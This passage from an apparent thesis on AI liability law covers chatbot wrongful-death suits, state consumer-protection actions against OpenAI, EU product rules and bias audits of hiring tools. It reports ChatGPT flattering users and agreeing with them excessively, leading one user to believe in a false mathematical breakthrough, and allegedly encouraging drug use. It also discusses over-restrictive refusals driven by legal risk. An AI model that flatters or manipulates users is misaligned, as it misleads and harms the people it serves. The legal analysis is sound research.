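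One of the October suits will test where the law draws the line between a product's design and the ideas it conveys. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says philosophical conversations with ChatGPT had persuaded him that life was suffering. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, his father said the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A book presenting the same ideas to a teenager would not be a defective product, so the family's better argument is probably that OpenAI let a 15-year-old have these conversations and designed ChatGPT to keep him talking.

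### What did the chatbot cause?

The claimants must also prove that the chatbot caused the harm. American courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, though they make exceptions. A family would have to show that a safer chatbot would probably have changed the outcome. Chat logs can help because they record what the model wrote and when, but they can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

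Causation is even harder to prove when the user attacks someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate sued in state court, and his sued in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge declined to pause the son's case while the mother's went ahead, because the two cases involve different questions about what ChatGPT contributed. The judge didn't decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

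Victims of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 have also sued OpenAI. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has asked the court to rule that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

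The defense that OpenAI could not have known about the danger looks weaker in seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families allege that the company had flagged the attacker's account for gun violence and failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Together, the two sets of cases give companies an incentive to monitor conversations less, since monitoring may reveal things that oblige them to act, and a company that monitors less can more easily argue that it didn't know.

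### Did the suits come before the safety changes?

The main suits and safety changes at the three companies fall in this order:

| Date | Company | Suit | Safety change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Character.AI | Garcia | Announces stronger protections for minors the same day |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Two Texas families sue on the 9th | Announces a separate model for teenagers on the 12th |
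| August 4, 2025 | OpenAI | None | Introduces reminders to take breaks |
| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI | Raine | Publishes plans for better safeguards the same day |
| September–October 2025 | Character.AI | Three more families sue in mid-September | Announces an end to open-ended chats for minors on October 29 |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI | None | Launches parental controls |
| November 6, 2025 | OpenAI | Seven suits | None |
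| January 20, 2026 | OpenAI | None | Begins rolling out age prediction |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI | None | Removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | A woman sues on the 9th over an alleged stalker | Suspends his account on the 8th |
| May 7, 2026 | OpenAI | None | Introduces Trusted Contact, which can alert a person the user has chosen |
| Early November 2026 | Google | Parents sue over Gemini in schools | Turns AI tools off by default for school accounts |

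Most of the larger changes came after a suit, but some came before. OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too flattering in April 2025, and it added break reminders three weeks before the Raines sued. In the stalking case, it suspended the alleged stalker's account a day before the woman sued. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge then ordered the account to stay locked, which made OpenAI's voluntary step a legal duty.

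The same-day announcements probably reflect publicity more than engineering. A company can decide to announce a safeguard when it learns that a suit or newspaper story is coming, but designing one takes more than a day. The later changes are better evidence that lawsuits affect engineering. The Raines complained that OpenAI lacked age checks and parental controls, and OpenAI introduced both within five months.

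The lawsuits were only one source of pressure. The FTC opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies in September 2025. OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction a few days later, on the day parents testified in the Senate. In October, California passed a law on companion chatbots that includes a right to sue. Meta, which was not a defendant in these early suits, announced parental controls for its AI characters the same month. It may have been trying to avoid similar suits, but it also faced the same inquiry and bad press.

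As the number of suits grows, timing also becomes weaker evidence that a suit led to a safety change. With dozens of cases against OpenAI, almost any safety change will follow one of them by a few weeks.

A North Carolina couple suing Google allege that their 13-year-old daughter exchanged thousands of messages with Gemini on a school laptop, many about suicide, before the school told them. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reports that Google changed the default for schools the same week the suit was filed, after heavy criticism from parents and schools. It is unclear whether the suit or the change came first. Schools that turn Google Search back on must also accept its AI features, so the change may protect fewer students than it seems to.

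Judging by the timeline, lawsuits probably sped up changes that reporters, parents and regulators were also demanding, and probably drew attention to the features that claimants criticized. They are unlikely to have been the only cause of the changes.

### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether a company sells it on a device or provides it over the internet. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, through laws that each member state must pass. Liability is strict, but the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

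Two changes make that proof easier. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that a product is defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered;
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

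If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The second presumption could matter most for AI developers because it connects liability to other rules. A developer that breaks a safety requirement of the AI Act could be fined and also find it harder to defend itself against claims from people its system injured. Companies also remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control or by a failure to provide a security update, which gives them a reason to keep maintaining a system after selling it.

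The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, and discrimination or a privacy violation alone is not enough for a claim. An applicant whom the hiring chatbot rejected would get nothing under the directive, as in most American product cases.

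The directive also doesn't treat information as a product. Its introductory text gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. A chatbot company could argue that a dangerous answer is information and that only the software behind it is a product. European courts would then face the same problem Judge Conway did.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bring claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presumed a link between a company's fault and what its AI did. The directive could have helped victims of discrimination, whom the product rules leave out. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) treats both directives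 as signs that lawmakers recognize how hard AI makes it for injured people to prove a case. With the second one withdrawn, only people whose injuries are covered by product law will get the extra help.

### Too much caution, or too little candor?

Critics of liability worry that it makes companies remove useful features along with dangerous ones. In the early 1980s, for example, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove manufacturers out of the market until the United States ran short of it. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a compensation fund. Tran discusses such funds as a possible model for AI.

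Legal risk encourages companies to make their chatbots refuse to discuss suicidal thoughts. If someone dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot, the family can sue, but a user who wanted to talk and got only a hotline number usually has no claim, even if the conversation would have helped. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made ChatGPT quite restrictive because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less useful to many people who had no such problems.

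But Altman said this while announcing plans to relax the restrictions. Companies compete for customers, who dislike chatbots that refuse too much. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained so strongly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. This commercial pressure is a reason to doubt that lawsuits alone will make chatbots uselessly cautious.

A safety measure can also create legal risk. OpenAI's age prediction sometimes mistakes adults for teenagers, and those adults can correct the error by submitting a selfie or identity document. The check may protect children and reduce product liability claims, but it requires the company or a contractor to handle sensitive data that privacy law protects.

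A more serious concern is that liability may discourage companies from disclosing known faults. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That October, it estimated that about 0.15% of its users, more than a million people, had conversations with clear signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Outside researchers and parents can use these disclosures, but so can claimants' lawyers, who need to show that OpenAI knew about the danger. The state suits of October 2026 already cite the company's admissions about an incident involving its AI agents.

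Federal evidence law generally bars claimants from using a later fix to prove that the earlier product was defective, so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their products. But the rule doesn't cover the internal test that found the fault. California's version doesn't apply to strict product liability claims, so it may be of little help to OpenAI in Proceeding No. 5431.

On the other side, Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that courts should hold companies accountable for the harm their chatbots cause. The economic argument is that a developer knows more than its users about how the model behaves and can make it safer at a lower cost. Without liability, the developer keeps the revenue from an engaging chatbot while families bear much of the loss. Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose information they would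 have kept to themselves, so the concern about silence is weaker than it first appears. But if a case settles, the public may never see the evidence.

The case for deterrence seems stronger than the objection when a fix is cheap and the harm is severe, as with parental controls. It is weaker for changes to a model's general behavior, because nobody yet knows how to remove the dangerous conversations without losing some helpful ones. Courts could make companies less likely to stay silent about faults by giving them credit for early disclosure, as the judge in the Walters case did for OpenAI's warnings.

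### No injured person, no claim

Product liability claims begin with an injury. If a chatbot recommends a lethal combination of drugs to 1,000 people and they all ignore it, nobody can recover damages, even though the design is just as dangerous as if one of them had died. When someone does die, the family can sue, as the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, did in May 2026. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use that led to son's* (2026) reports that they accuse ChatGPT of acting as his "drug coach". A company that waits for claims will learn about such a fault only after someone has died.

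Product liability also doesn't cover some injuries. According to Mondaq, a federal judge dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings in December 2025 because New York law requires a physical injury in product cases. Claims that a chatbot left millions of people slightly more dependent on it or slightly worse at thinking for themselves would face the same obstacle in New York. Each person's loss would also be small and hard to trace to the chatbot.

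Even when an injury is clear, the developer that could have prevented it may not be liable for it. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, a patient may be able to sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the developer would be liable. The local company can add warnings and filters. The developer trained the model and could correct it for everyone who uses it, but has less legal reason to do so.

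## What does consumer protection law make companies careful about?

Consumer protection law can apply to an AI system before it injures anyone. A government that sues over deception has to show only that a company was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, whereas a family can bring a product liability claim only after someone has been hurt. But consumer protection law is easiest to apply when the company has made a false promise about the system.

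### Deception and unfairness

The FTC has used the same basic test for deception under Section 5 since 1983. A company deceives consumers if:

- it makes a statement, leaves something out or follows a practice that is likely to mislead them;
- they are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices.

The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If a vendor says its chatbot is 95% accurate without testing it, the claim is deceptive even if it happens to be right.

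An unfairness case needs no false statement, but it takes more evidence. Under the test Congress wrote into Section 5 in 1994, the FTC must prove that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Lost money and damaged health count as injuries, and a small loss to many people can be substantial. Emotional distress alone usually doesn't count.

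Suppose two companies sell companion chatbots to teenagers. The first company's chatbot mishandles 5% of conversations about self-harm, and the company has never said anything about safety. The second company's chatbot mishandles 1%, but the company advertises it as completely safe. A regulator could build a deception case against the second company from one advertisement and one set of test results, even though its chatbot is much safer. To act against the first company, the regulator would probably have to prove all three parts of unfairness, including that the harm outweighs the benefits to other users.

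A company can break consumer protection law by staying silent. A statement can be deceptive if it leaves out a fact that customers need in order to understand it. Failing to warn customers can also be unfair, even when it isn't deceptive. The FTC reached that conclusion in a 1984 case against International Harvester, which had not properly warned drivers that its tractors could spray hot fuel on them. It found the failure unfair because the injuries were severe, drivers could not avoid a danger they didn't know about, and a warning would have cost little by comparison.

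Every state has its own consumer protection law, and many state courts look to the FTC's interpretations. Florida's courts have used the three-part injury test, but also an older test, under which a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral, unethical or oppressive. Florida can seek a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, while the FTC normally can't obtain a penalty for a first deceptive advertisement.

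A Texas case from September 2024 shows how a state can turn an AI error into a deception claim. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a tool that summarized patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate, a claim the state could not have made against a competitor that published no error rate. The company denied wrongdoing and settled without paying a penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculated any such figure it advertised.

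### Federal cases over false claims about AI

Most of the FTC's AI cases concern exaggerated advertising. DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer, and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was right only 53% of the time on general text. Orders in these cases typically bar the company from repeating such a claim without evidence. The company can comply by testing and improving its product, or by deleting the claim.

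The 2024 case against Rytr was different because the FTC accused the company of giving its customers the means to deceive others, not of lying itself. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could turn a few keywords into a detailed customer review, with facts the user had never supplied. Some subscribers produced thousands of reviews. The FTC also alleged that offering the service was unfair. Its final order in December 2024 barred Rytr from selling a service that generated reviews.

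Two commissioners had dissented from the Rytr order, and after a change of administration their view prevailed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency set aside the order in December 2025, concluding that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements for deception or unfairness. It has continued to pursue false advertising. In August 2025, for example, it sued Air AI over claims about how much money its customers would make.

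Federal enforcement has moved closer to letting a company sell a risky AI tool as long as it describes the tool honestly. The FTC's proposed 2026 policy statement is consistent with this shift, since it doesn't treat hallucinations as violations in themselves. A developer worried only about the FTC now has more reason to spend money on checking its advertisements than on preventing customers from misusing its product.

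Securities law gives investors a similar claim. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed the app's purchases, when workers in the Philippines were making them by hand. Shareholders also sue. Cornerstone Research and Stanford Law School counted 15 AI-related securities class actions in 2024, up from seven the year before.

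These cases protect investors, who may be happy with a product that harms its users. They also give companies a reason to stay silent. In *Macquarie v. Moab*, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors can use the main federal ban on misleading statements to sue over a half-truth, but not over a "pure omission", where a company says nothing at all on a subject.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

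States widened their aims as the FTC narrowed its own. Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over advice ChatGPT allegedly gave the suspect in the Florida State University shooting, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had only supplied publicly available facts. On June 1, the state filed a civil suit against the company and Sam Altman personally. Four of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) are under the state's consumer protection statute.

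| Count | Claim | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair practices | OpenAI sold a dangerous product without adequate warnings, testing or age checks |
| 2 | Unconscionable practices | Users, including children, had to accept terms they could not understand or negotiate |
| 3 | Deceptive practices | OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, abilities, testing and human qualities |
| 4 | Unfair practices based on children's privacy law | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without parental consent |
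| 5 and 6 | Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI and Altman failed to take reasonable care and ignored known dangers |
| 7 and 8 | Strict liability | ChatGPT had a defective design and inadequate warnings |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation (OpenAI only) | OpenAI told families that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
| 10 | Public nuisance | ChatGPT endangers public health and safety in Florida |

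Florida's deception case depends on setting OpenAI's statements against other evidence:

- **Teenagers.** OpenAI advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida cites researchers who posed as teenagers and received plans for drug use and self-injury.
- **Priorities.** OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission". Florida alleges that the company devoted 1% to 2% of its computing power to a safety team it had promised 20%, and tested GPT-4o for one week instead of the months it needed.
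- **Health.** OpenAI's posts encouraged people to use ChatGPT to manage their healthcare. Florida cites a study in which people using AI chatbots misdiagnosed themselves as often as people without them.
- **Expertise.** Altman described GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida describes lawyers whom courts fined for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Some of these statements are easier to challenge than others. OpenAI could defend the line about experts as "puffery", a boast too vague for a reasonable customer to rely on. The promise about teenagers is more specific, though "helps keep" is weaker than "keeps". Florida also says that OpenAI has taken no steps to prevent minors from using ChatGPT, but does not mention the age prediction system that the company began rolling out in January 2026.

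The state wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting or failing to warn about ChatGPT's risks, and from collecting young children's data without notice and consent. It also seeks damages, legal costs and the $10,000 penalties. Florida says that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted one willful violation for each of 20,000 children, the penalties could reach $200 million. It is unclear how courts would count violations by a chatbot, so these penalties are much harder to estimate than what a company would owe for a voiceprint in Illinois.

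Florida brought only state-law claims, using the federal children's privacy law as a standard for what is unfair. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026).

Two weeks later, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida also requested a temporary injunction to bar minors from ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Such an order would go far beyond correcting an advertisement. The state argued that OpenAI's own leaders had publicly endorsed such limits.

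### From a subpoena to eight more suits

On June 12, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena demands records about advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and how the company keeps users engaged, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). It also covers *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. The same coalition had sent a warning letter to OpenAI and several competitors the previous December.

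Harvey calls this the first major investigation of how a chatbot behaves, though in 2025 the FTC had already asked seven companies about their chatbots' effects on children. The subpoena doesn't accuse OpenAI of anything, but it could let the states compare the company's internal test results with its public statements, as they would need to do in a deception case. OpenAI had also just filed confidentially to go public, and would have to tell investors about an investigation of this size.

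Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the suits, which share outside lawyers. The states mainly claim that OpenAI promised safety without good grounds, especially to parents. They argue that even the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ are falsely reassuring. They also make claims about children's data, and Iowa adds a separate count over the testing of AI agents.

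The eight states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and said it would work with states on rules for the whole industry.

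The coalition is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, and all but one of its members are Republicans. But *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the same strategy has already won $942 million from Meta. Suits are also more likely when a state can bring them without first finding money for a large legal team. Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, sought approval to hire a private law firm for a contingent fee, which the firm earns only if the state recovers money. Counting Florida's case, OpenAI now has to defend similar claims in nine state courts, and winning in one would not end the others.

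### Flattery and dependence as consumer harms

No general US law forbids chatbots from flattering people or making them dependent. Privacy law applies poorly because a chatbot that does this may still handle users' data correctly, and product liability law may require a physical injury. Consumer protection law gives the states two ways around these obstacles.

The first approach is to treat the way a chatbot talks as a deceptive statement. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT falsely represents itself as having human qualities by saying "I", using emotional language and talking like a friend. This argument is more plausible for a young child than for an adult, since most adults know they are talking to software. But adults could still be misled about narrower things, such as whether the chatbot's praise reflects a real assessment of their work.

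The second approach is to call the design unfair because it promotes compulsive use. Florida's best example is Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had not finished high school. ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. A former OpenAI researcher found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. It also told him he would need a paid subscription to continue his work, and he bought one. The payment matters legally because it is a financial injury, which courts recognize more readily than disappointment or loneliness.

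Florida's broader evidence is weaker. Florida cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but "yes" may have been the right answer to many of the questions. In a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

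OpenAI could reply that adults can avoid the harm by closing the app, and that many people benefit from a friendly chatbot. The states would answer that people can't avoid a danger the company never warned them about, and that children are poor judges of it. No court has yet decided whether sycophancy is deceptive or unfair.

If the states win, the details of the court's order will determine what OpenAI works on. Florida has asked the court to act against ChatGPT's use of first-person language and its tendency to prolong conversations. A court could easily check whether a chatbot says "I", but removing the word wouldn't stop it from praising a false theorem. An order to measure and reduce unjustified agreement would address that problem more directly, but the parties would first have to settle on a way to measure it.

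### A suit to stop frontier development

The widest use of consumer protection law so far came on November 12, 2026, when four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) blames these systems for spreading bioweapons and cyberattacks.

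The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. Much of their evidence consists of warnings from the companies' own executives.

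The suit faces several obstacles:

- **Standing.** Since 2004, private claimants under this law have had to show that the practice cost them money or property. California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organization can qualify by diverting resources to respond to a practice, but money spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. The state's attorney general wouldn't need to show a loss.
- **A law to break.** An "unlawful" practice has to violate some other law, and no statute bans the development of superintelligence. The nonprofits would have to find a violation in laws written for other purposes, or show that the practice is unfair. California courts disagree about the test for unfairness in consumer cases.
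- **The legislature's choice.** California already regulates frontier developers through SB 53, which requires them to publish safety frameworks. The companies can argue that legislators considered the danger and chose disclosure over a ban.
- **The judge's role.** California courts sometimes decline to issue orders that would require them to settle complex economic policy. Halting an industry is an obvious candidate.
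- **Future harm.** The nonprofits can point to past cyberattacks, but the worst harms they describe haven't happened. They would need to persuade the judge that the threat is serious enough to justify an order now.

Private claimants under this law can obtain an order to change the practice and the return of money or property, but not damages or civil penalties. A developer estimating its expected legal cost would count no damages and a seemingly small chance of losing, but an order to stop building models could eliminate most of its business. Even so, a company that expects to win has little reason to change how it develops AI, and no single safety measure would clearly satisfy the claim.

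### Promise less, disclose less or test more?

A company that fears liability for a false safety claim can test its product or stop making the claim. Suppose a false claim would cost the company $40 million, an untested claim has a 50% chance of proving false, and $6 million of testing and repairs would reduce that chance to 10%.

If advertising safety brings in $12 million, the company expects to lose $8 million on an untested claim but gain $2 million on a tested one, so it pays for the testing. If the advertising brings in only $8 million, even a tested claim loses $2 million, so the company does best to skip the testing and make no safety claim. Liability deters the untested claim in both cases, but it improves the product only when customers value safety enough to make a tested claim profitable. Schools and parents probably do, while adults looking for an entertaining companion may not.

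The evidence that companies now promise less is thin. OpenAI once told users that ChatGPT's memory made it "more helpful as you chat", and Florida notes that the company later changed this to a more modest claim about relevant, personalized responses. OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission description in its 2024 tax filing. But neither change shows that lawyers were worried about deception claims, and OpenAI was restructuring its business when it dropped "safely". Apple withdrew an advertisement for a more personal version of its assistant Siri in March 2025, shortly before customers sued, but it had just delayed that version.

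OpenAI still advertises safety. When Florida sued, it called safety central to its mission. After the eight states attacked its promises to parents, it said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", a claim those states can now try to disprove. Customers and politicians evidently want reassurance enough that the company accepts some legal risk to provide it.

Consumer protection suits could discourage companies from disclosing risks, because state attorneys general use companies' own statements against them. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 warned that the model could give advice on committing crimes. The Florida Attorney General quotes that warning as proof that the company knew of the danger, which would help show that its violations were willful. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's 2025 admission that an update had made GPT-4o "overly supportive but disingenuous".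 Iowa's attorney general used Altman's remark that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

Stan compares the new suits with the states' campaign against tobacco companies in the 1990s. The comparison is imperfect because tobacco companies publicly denied dangers they knew about, while AI companies have publicized many of the risks of their products. If courts treat those warnings mainly as confessions, companies will have reason to publish fewer of them.

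There is no clear sign yet that companies are avoiding tests to keep from learning about harms. OpenAI released its estimate of how many users discussed suicide two months after the Raine family sued. Refusing to test would also be risky in Florida, where a violation is willful if the company *should* have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A regulator could use the absence of testing as evidence against the company.

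Some evidence suggests that consumer protection law leads companies to do more safety work. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls, in August 2026, two months after Florida's suit and the 42-state subpoena. But the company was also facing private injury suits, so the change can't be attributed to consumer protection law alone.

Unfairness law is the best answer to the worry about silence, because a company can't escape it by promising nothing. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC called this unfair because, it said, the chain hadn't taken reasonable precautions, such as testing the system's accuracy. Under the settlement, Rite Aid can't use face recognition for security for five years and must test any similar system it uses later. Florida's first count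 likewise accuses OpenAI of selling ChatGPT without adequate safety testing, which would be a problem whatever the company had advertised.

How well consumer protection law works depends on who enforces it. The Rytr reversal suggests that the FTC will bring few cases against AI products whose makers describe them honestly, so the states will have to bring most of them. Disclosure rules can also help. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and penalizes materially false statements about those risks. It doesn't require them to publish how often their chatbots flatter people, so a developer can still reduce its legal risk by saying less about flattery.

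## What does anti-discrimination law make companies measure?

In 1978, federal agencies agreed on a simple calculation for measuring bias in hiring, and many employers and software vendors still use it. An employer needs to know who applied and who passed, but not how the hiring tool works. Courts and regulators have no agreed way to measure a chatbot's flattery.

### Intent and effect

*Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. According to the EEOC, the tutoring company iTutorGroup did this by programming its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company paid $365,000 to settle the case in 2023.

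A disparate impact claim doesn't require intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognized such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. Black workers met these requirements much less often than white workers, and the company couldn't show that either one predicted job performance. Congress added disparate impact to the text of Title VII in 1991.

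A screening model trained on a company's past hires can copy an old bias without anyone intending or noticing it. Disparate impact law gives the company a legal reason to check for this bias.

### The four-fifths rule

The calculation comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. It compares how often each group passes a test or screen:

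> impact ratio = pass rate of the group ÷ pass rate of the group that does best

Under the *four-fifths rule*, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if its ratio to the highest group's rate is below 0.80. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass a screen. The women's ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70, which is below the threshold. The ratio would have reached 0.80 if six more women had passed.

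The guidelines treat the four-fifths threshold as a rule of thumb. If six of ten men and four of ten women pass, the ratio of their pass rates is only 0.67, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,400 of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.90, which is above the threshold, but chance would almost never produce such a difference, and a court could still find a disparate impact. Since AI tools often screen thousands of people, an employer that checks only the ratio can miss a bias that a statistical test would detect.

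The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chooses the right people. In a hypothetical example, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 in each group could do the job well.

| Tool | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | Capable men who pass | Capable women who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly accurate | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
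| Accurate only for men | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 38 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

The random tool has a perfect ratio, though it rejects half of the capable applicants. The tool that is accurate only for men has the same ratio, even though a capable woman is about half as likely to pass as a capable man. The mostly accurate tool finds nearly all the capable applicants of both sexes, but it is the only one to fail. Its low ratio does reveal a problem, because the tool passes 22 unsuitable men but only six unsuitable women. But an employer that looked only at the ratio would prefer either of the other two tools, which reject many more capable applicants.

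### How the rule got into hiring software

Vendors of hiring assessments adopted the four-fifths rule early. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas, Kleinberg and Levy, 2020) studied what 18 of them said publicly about their products. Some described checking a model's pass rates for gaps between groups, removing the inputs that caused a gap, retraining the model and checking again. One of them, pymetrics, had released free software for such tests in 2018.

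The rule suits software development because an engineer can check it automatically, without waiting months to see how new hires perform. Raghavan and colleagues warned that a model with equal pass rates could still predict performance less well for one group, as in the last row of the table. To detect this, a vendor needs performance data from its customers, and most customers never learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

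### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit must report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it doesn't have to cover age or disability, or check whether the tool predicts performance. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and comply, although plaintiffs could use that figure as evidence in a Title VII suit.

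In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nearly all the ratios in those audits were above 0.80.

The missing audits don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, carries more weight than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion based on other factors. Lawmakers had wanted to cover tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, but the city chose this narrow definition and left employers to decide whether their own tools met it. Only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give a score, and an employer that decides its tool isn't covered doesn't have to tell anyone.

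This discretion could also explain the good results. An employer with a bad ratio can avoid publishing it by deciding that its recruiters make the real decisions, so the published audits may come mostly from employers whose tools did well.

Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day, which could exceed half a million dollars a year for one tool. But the city has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and rejected applicants rarely know that a tool was involved. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that city staff had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the right department.

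Local Law 144 therefore gives the thesis some support. The law clearly required employers to measure, but a penalty was unlikely, and few employers published a measurement.

### How a software vendor became a defendant

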